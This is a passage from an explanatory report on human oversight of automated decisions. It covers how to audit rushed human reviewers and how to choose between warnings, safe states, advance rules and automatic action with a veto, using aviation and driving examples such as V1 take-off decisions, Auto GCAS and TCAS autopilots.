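| Median review time | 38 seconds | 26 seconds |
| Reviews shorter than 24 seconds | 10% | 40% |
| Seeded errors caught | 44 of 60 (73%) | 33 of 60 (55%) |

The median review time is above the minimum on both shifts, so reporting only medians would hide the problem at night. Night reviewers caught 18 percentage points fewer errors, although the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 35 points. They also received twice as many recommendations an hour, so the auditor should look at staffing before blaming individuals.

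Overrides are harder to interpret, because reviewers can make many mistakes even when the override rate is close to the error rate. Suppose that 294 of the 5,880 real recommendations (5%) were wrong and reviewers rejected 300 (5.1%). If experts find that only 180 of those rejections were correct, reviewers missed 114 errors and rejected 120 good recommendations.

The EDPS cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system for assessing the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. Like the RisCanvi agreement rate, that figure could result from careful or careless review. Auditors therefore have to check a random sample of accepted recommendations as well as the rejected ones, without knowing what the reviewer decided.

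The effort an override takes also affects how often people make one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. If accepting takes one click and rejecting requires a written explanation, auditors should expect too few overrides.

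People can improve every one of these figures without checking any better:

| Figure | How people can game it | How an auditor can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of times | Leave easy cases open to raise the average | Compare time on screen with active time |
| Share below the minimum | Wait for the timer, then click "accept" | Look for times bunched just above the minimum with no rise in errors caught |
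| Seeded errors caught | Use obvious errors, warn colleagues or reject anything odd | Have outsiders write the errors, and count good recommendations rejected |
| Correct overrides | Override only the clearest mistakes | Check a sample of accepted cases too |
| Trend by shift and workload | Test only in quiet periods, or report monthly averages | Report the busiest hours separately |

Airport screening already uses seeded errors. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional weapons into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and immediately shows screeners whether they caught them. Immediate feedback suits training, but auditors should delay it so that it doesn't inflate the next results.

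Auditors should also compare the minimum with the organisation's targets. A reviewer who spends at least 24 seconds on each case can finish no more than 150 an hour, so a quota of 200 an hour makes compliance impossible. The EDPS describes such pressure in Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent automated debt notices to people on welfare. Employees were responsible for reviewing the notices, but many processed them without a proper check because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

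The organisation should measure the detection curve again whenever the software changes, because a new version may make different errors. If the new errors are harder to see, reviewers who still meet the 24-second minimum will catch fewer of them.

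## What to do when the window is too short

Sometimes the time available is too short for a useful check, even after an organisation has set a sensible minimum. The table lists seven remedies in the order an engineer should try them, starting with those that preserve the most human judgement.

| Choice | When it can work | Cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Warn earlier | Software can predict the danger sooner | More false alarms | People stop believing the warnings |
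| 2. Simplify the decision | People spend most of the time interpreting | Less detail to check | The simple message is wrong |
| 3. Reduce the number of cases | Avoidable cases take up time | Some cases get no human review | The filter removes a case that mattered |
| 4. Hold in a safe state until someone decides | Waiting does no harm | Delay | The state is less safe than it seemed |
| 5. Decide in advance when the system may act | Someone can foresee and measure the conditions | Mistakes in exceptional cases | Sensors misread the conditions |
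| 6. Let the system act, with a veto | A person can stop or undo a wrong action | Unneeded actions | Nobody can judge the action in time |
| 7. Stop counting the person as a safeguard | Nobody can check in time | The automation needs its own proof of safety | The organisation still relies on the person |

### Warning earlier

An earlier warning relies on a longer forecast, so it is more likely to be false. Dismissing false alarms can use up the time the earlier warning was meant to provide.

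Suppose that software warns a supervisor when driverless vehicles in a port may collide. There are two real dangers an hour, and each warning takes 20 seconds to check, whether it is real or false. Errors in the vehicles' predicted positions grow with the length of the forecast, so the area where they might meet grows with its square. If warning 30 seconds ahead produces 20 false alarms an hour, warning 60 seconds ahead produces 80. The queueing formula used earlier for reviewers gives:

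| Warning time | False alarms an hour | Share of warnings that are real | Average wait before the check | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 20 | 9% | 1 s | 29 s |
| 60 s | 80 | 2.4% | 8 s | 52 s |
| 70 s | 109 | 1.8% | 16 s | 54 s |
| 80 s | 142 | 1.4% | 40 s | 40 s |
| 90 s | 180 | 1.1% | Grows without limit | None |

Warning the supervisor at 70 seconds instead of 60 gives them two more seconds but adds 29 false alarms an hour. At 80 seconds they have less time than at 60, and at 90 seconds warnings arrive faster than anyone can check them. A real supervisor would probably stop taking the warnings seriously well before that, which is why the organisers of the grid competition gave each agent an attention budget.

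### Simpler decisions and fewer cases

People can decide faster if the display does some of the interpretation for them. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives the example of an "Engine failure" alert during take-off. The pilot should stop if the aircraft is below a certain speed and continue if it is above that speed. Pilots sometimes get this wrong, so Inagaki suggested that the display show "Go" or "Abort" instead.

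However, a pilot who sees only "Abort" has less information with which to question it. Inagaki and two colleagues also found in experiments that better displays alone could not match the accuracy achieved when authority could also pass to the computer.

Designers can also delay alerts that do not need an immediate decision. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 25 seconds have passed since it reached decision speed. This keeps the pilots' attention on the take-off, but it is safe only if the response to the fire can wait that long.

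Preventing such cases is better still. When TCAS announces nearby traffic, an Airbus function reduces the aircraft's climb or descent rate earlier, which makes a collision advisory less likely. Similarly, IATA recommends that pilots normally climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet per minute within 1,000 feet of their assigned altitude. But as advisories become rarer, pilots will get even less practice at responding to them.

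### Waiting safely or deciding in advance

If the recommendation still leaves too little time, the system may be able to wait. A train can stand at a signal, and an insurer can leave a claim open. But often the system can wait safely only for a limited time. If a drone can hover for ten minutes, an operator who needs twelve minutes to decide still won't have enough time.

A crew accelerating down a runway cannot pause to deliberate, so they do most of the difficult work of deciding beforehand. Before take-off they obtain a decision speed, V1, based on factors such as weight, weather and runway length. According to SKYbrary's *Rejected Takeoff*, an airliner should be able to stop safely if the crew decides to stop at or below V1 and responds immediately. Above V1, the crew should stop only for a strong reason.

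A rule made in advance does not help if people break it under pressure. *Rejecting a Takeoff After V1* (van Es, 2010) points out that crews still sometimes reject take-offs above V1. This is rare but can result in a serious accident.

### When the computer should decide a take-off

Even with the rule, a pilot has only one or two seconds to recognise an engine alert, analyse it, decide and pull back the throttles. Inagaki used a probability model to ask whether the pilot or a computer should make this decision. It compares the expected loss under each arrangement and makes three main assumptions:

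- The sensor sometimes gives a false alert.
- The pilot may misread the situation, because a burst tyre or a bird strike can resemble an engine failure, or may hesitate because the cause is unclear.
- Wrong and late decisions both do harm, and the amount depends on the situation.

Under these assumptions, the pilot should decide when the aircraft is far below V1, and the computer should decide when it is almost at V1 and the pilot might hesitate. Between those speeds, the better choice depends on the circumstances.

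The argument works because a correct decision can become harmful before the pilot acts on it. Suppose V1 is 140 knots, the aircraft gains 4 knots a second, and it can brake at 3 m/s². An alert sounds at 136 knots. The pilot correctly decides to stop but takes two seconds to begin, by which time the aircraft is moving at 144 knots. It now needs about 120 metres more runway than if it had begun braking at V1. If the runway is only just long enough for a stop from V1, the aircraft will run off the end at about 53 knots.

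A simplified calculation, using invented numbers instead of Inagaki's, shows where authority might pass to the computer. It assumes that 10% of alerts are false and that an unnecessary stop has a loss of 1, so a computer that stops after every alert has an expected loss of 0.10. A pilot recognises half of the false alerts, which reduces that loss to 0.05, but a stop that begins after V1 adds a loss of 20. Pilots' response times follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 1.5 seconds and a spread of 0.3.

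| Time from alert to V1 | Chance that the pilot is late | Expected loss, pilot decides | Expected loss, computer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.05% | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| 3 s | 1% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| 2 s | 17% | 3.4 | 0.10 |
| 1 s | 91% | 18 | 0.10 |

The two losses are equal about 3.5 seconds before V1, when the aircraft is 14 knots below it. If half of all alerts were false, that point would move only to 2.9 seconds before V1, because the pilot's chance of being late rises so steeply. A late pilot might also follow the rule and continue the take-off. If that added a loss of only 2 instead of 20, and 10% of alerts were false, authority would pass to the computer 2.7 seconds before V1.

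Some evidence supports the assumption that pilots hesitate. Harris and Khan, in *Response time to reject a takeoff*, tested 16 professional pilots in a simulator. The pilots responded faster as the aircraft's speed increased, but just before V1, when they had the least time to spare, their response times rose sharply.

### Warning a driver or braking automatically

Inagaki and Sheridan (2012), in *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, compare a warning with automatic action in a car. The vehicle ahead slows sharply, and the driver has not braked. If the software's two judgements fail independently, then

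chance that a warning prevents the accident = *d* × *n* × *r*

chance that automatic braking prevents it = *d* × *n*

where *d* is the chance that the software recognises the danger, *n* is the chance that it notices the driver isn't braking, and *r* is the chance that the driver responds to the warning properly and in time. If these are 95%, 99% and 80%, the warning prevents 75% of accidents and automatic braking prevents 94%.

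But a false alarm does more harm if the car brakes, because another vehicle may hit it from behind. Suppose there are 100,000 safe situations for every dangerous one, and the software mistakes 0.1% of the safe ones for dangers. The car will brake unnecessarily about 100 times for each real danger. If false warnings do no harm, automatic braking is better than a warning only if an accident does more than about 530 times as much harm as unnecessary braking.

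Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that the software could reduce its false alarms by collecting more information and deciding as late as possible. A late warning leaves the driver less time to respond, but automatic braking doesn't have to allow for a human reaction, so a system that acts by itself can wait longer than one that only warns.

### The US Air Force's automatic pull-up

The US Air Force uses this advantage in its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS. When an F-16 is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g and then returns control to the pilot. Earlier systems mainly gave warnings, which did not help pilots who were disoriented, or who had lost consciousness under high g-forces and so had no usable decision window.

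Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) describe three design rules in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*. In order of priority, the system must do no harm, must not interfere with the mission, and must avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and might do so if it kept interrupting them.

To find out how long Auto GCAS could wait before acting, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They also rated their anxiety, so that researchers could tell whether each pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. The results showed when an automatic recovery would stop being a nuisance. The "nuisance budget" is the time between that moment and the last moment when a full-strength recovery would clear the ground. The system therefore acts after a pilot would normally have pulled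 up, but while the aircraft can still recover.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts are undated, so one may be older, and both come from organisations that developed the system. The often-quoted 98% is the share of past ground collisions that the system was meant to prevent, not a success rate measured in service.

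The Air Force does not appear to have published a rate of unwanted Auto-GCAS activations. Air Force Reserve Command mentions a team that tests fixes for problems found in the field, so the system has had faults, but their frequency is unknown. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) reports that F-16 pilots generally trusted the system to an appropriate degree.

The same study found that a cue on the pilots' display, two arrows that move towards each other as an automatic recovery approaches, could change how they fly. Lyons and colleagues had warned that pilots might use the arrows to take greater risks near the ground. The system could then prevent some accidents but encourage the behaviour that causes others.

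A version for light aircraft shows how hard it is to avoid unwanted activations. Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA's Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, tested it in more than 60,000 simulated conditions, and it prevented a collision in 98.5% of them. They then ran the software on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. It would have taken control unnecessarily on more than 30% of those flights, or roughly one such flight for every 75 minutes of flying.

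Many of these activations happened near airports, where pilots fly close to the ground on purpose. Some came during touch-and-go landings and emergency practice. These results do not apply to the F-16 system, which runs different software on a much more manoeuvrable aircraft. Hook and colleagues concluded that the light-aircraft version needed further tuning.

### Autopilots that fly collision advisories

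Airbus developed its autopilot function for TCAS after a disaster in which air traffic control and TCAS gave different instructions. According to Airbus' *Preventing mid-air collisions with smart automation* (2023), the aim was to prevent crews from overreacting or reacting incorrectly.

The autopilot is more consistent than a pilot but not always much quicker. It starts the manoeuvre within three to five seconds and accelerates at 0.15 to 0.25 g, according to SKYbrary's *Autopilot/Flight Director (AP/FD) TCAS capability*. It also adds 200 feet per minute to the required climb or descent rate. In the opening example of two airliners 25 seconds apart, the autopilot would gain about 480 to 570 feet, compared with 460 feet for a pilot who responds exactly as TCAS assumes. Since many pilots respond late or weakly, most of the benefit probably comes from preventing poor responses.

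A European trial, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, found that automatic responses cut the delay to four seconds or less. In another experiment, Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, report that automation made full compliance more common but greatly reduced the share of time in compliance when the aircraft had to climb through the other aircraft's altitude. This may be because pilots overrode the autopilot when it took them towards that altitude.

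The autopilot follows TCAS advisories, so it will also fly unnecessary ones. Nobody appears to have published a count of these manoeuvres in airline service.

### What a veto can do

The autopilot flies the TCAS advisory unless the pilot overrides it. An override can stop a manoeuvre that is clearly going wrong, such as a descent when TCAS has called for a climb. But it does not protect against a wrong advisory, because pilots cannot recognise one in a few seconds. A safety case should count the override as protection only against errors that people have shown they can catch in the time available.

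A veto can still save time when the work has several steps. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of a reactor emergency in which operators or automation had to shut off the flow through a pipe. The crew finished soonest on average when the automation acted after giving the operator a limited time to object. Their mental workload was lowest when the automation acted first and told them afterwards. The best arrangement therefore depends partly on whether the crew is short of time for this task or has too many other tasks.

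### Responsibility and unexpected errors

Critics object that if no person makes the decision, nobody is responsible for it and nobody is there to notice an error the designers never imagined. Responsibility is a real concern. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, asks who, if anyone, is morally responsible when an autonomous system causes harm that nobody foresaw.

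Defenders reply that a person without time to decide can neither check the recommendation nor take responsibility for it. Inagaki and Sheridan argue that it may be unwise to blame an operator who had formal authority but almost no time to use it. Blaming that operator also draws attention away from the people who chose the software and set its limits, who may have had months to think. If an organisation states openly that the system makes the decision, it can hold those people responsible.

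The reply is less convincing for unexpected errors. A calculation like Inagaki's includes only the kinds of error somebody has thought of, and people sometimes notice something odd in a second or two. One officer on the *Vincennes* suspected the aircraft was a commercial flight, but nobody resolved the doubt before the captain fired.

An organisation can keep some of this human ability by having people review every automatic action afterwards and giving them the power to switch the system off. These reviewers may prevent a second failure, though not the first. Such review works poorly if one fault can affect hundreds of vehicles or weapons at once, which is a reason to introduce these systems slowly.

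### Choosing a remedy

The time margin in the table below is based on the time within which 95% of trained people finish, so a margin of 0% means that one in twenty runs out of time. "More accurate" means making decisions that do less harm overall.

The engineer should measure the margin again after each of the first three remedies and move down the table only if the margin is still negative. The boundary at −50% is a rule of thumb, and each organisation should set its own from tests. In the invented take-off example, 95% of pilots respond within about 2.5 seconds, so an alert two seconds before V1 gives a margin of about −20%. Because the margin is negative and a late stop cannot be undone, the conditions for action should be fixed in advance. If the table calls for a safe state and none exists, the organisation should not use the system for that decision.

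| Measured time margin | Can people undo a wrong action? | More accurate | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% or more | Yes or no | Person using the aid | Keep the human check |
| 0% or more | Yes or no | Aid alone | Simplify the decision |
| Below 0% because of a physical deadline | Yes or no | Person, given enough time | Warn earlier |
| Below 0% because of a queue | Yes or no | Person, given enough time | Reduce the number of cases |
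| Still below 0% | Yes or no | Person, given enough time | Hold in a safe state until someone decides |
| Still between −50% and 0% | No | Aid alone | Decide in advance when the system may act |
| Still between −50% and 0% | Yes | Aid alone | Let the system act, with a veto |
| Still below −50% | Yes or no | Aid alone | Let the system act within fixed limits, and stop counting the person as a safeguard |
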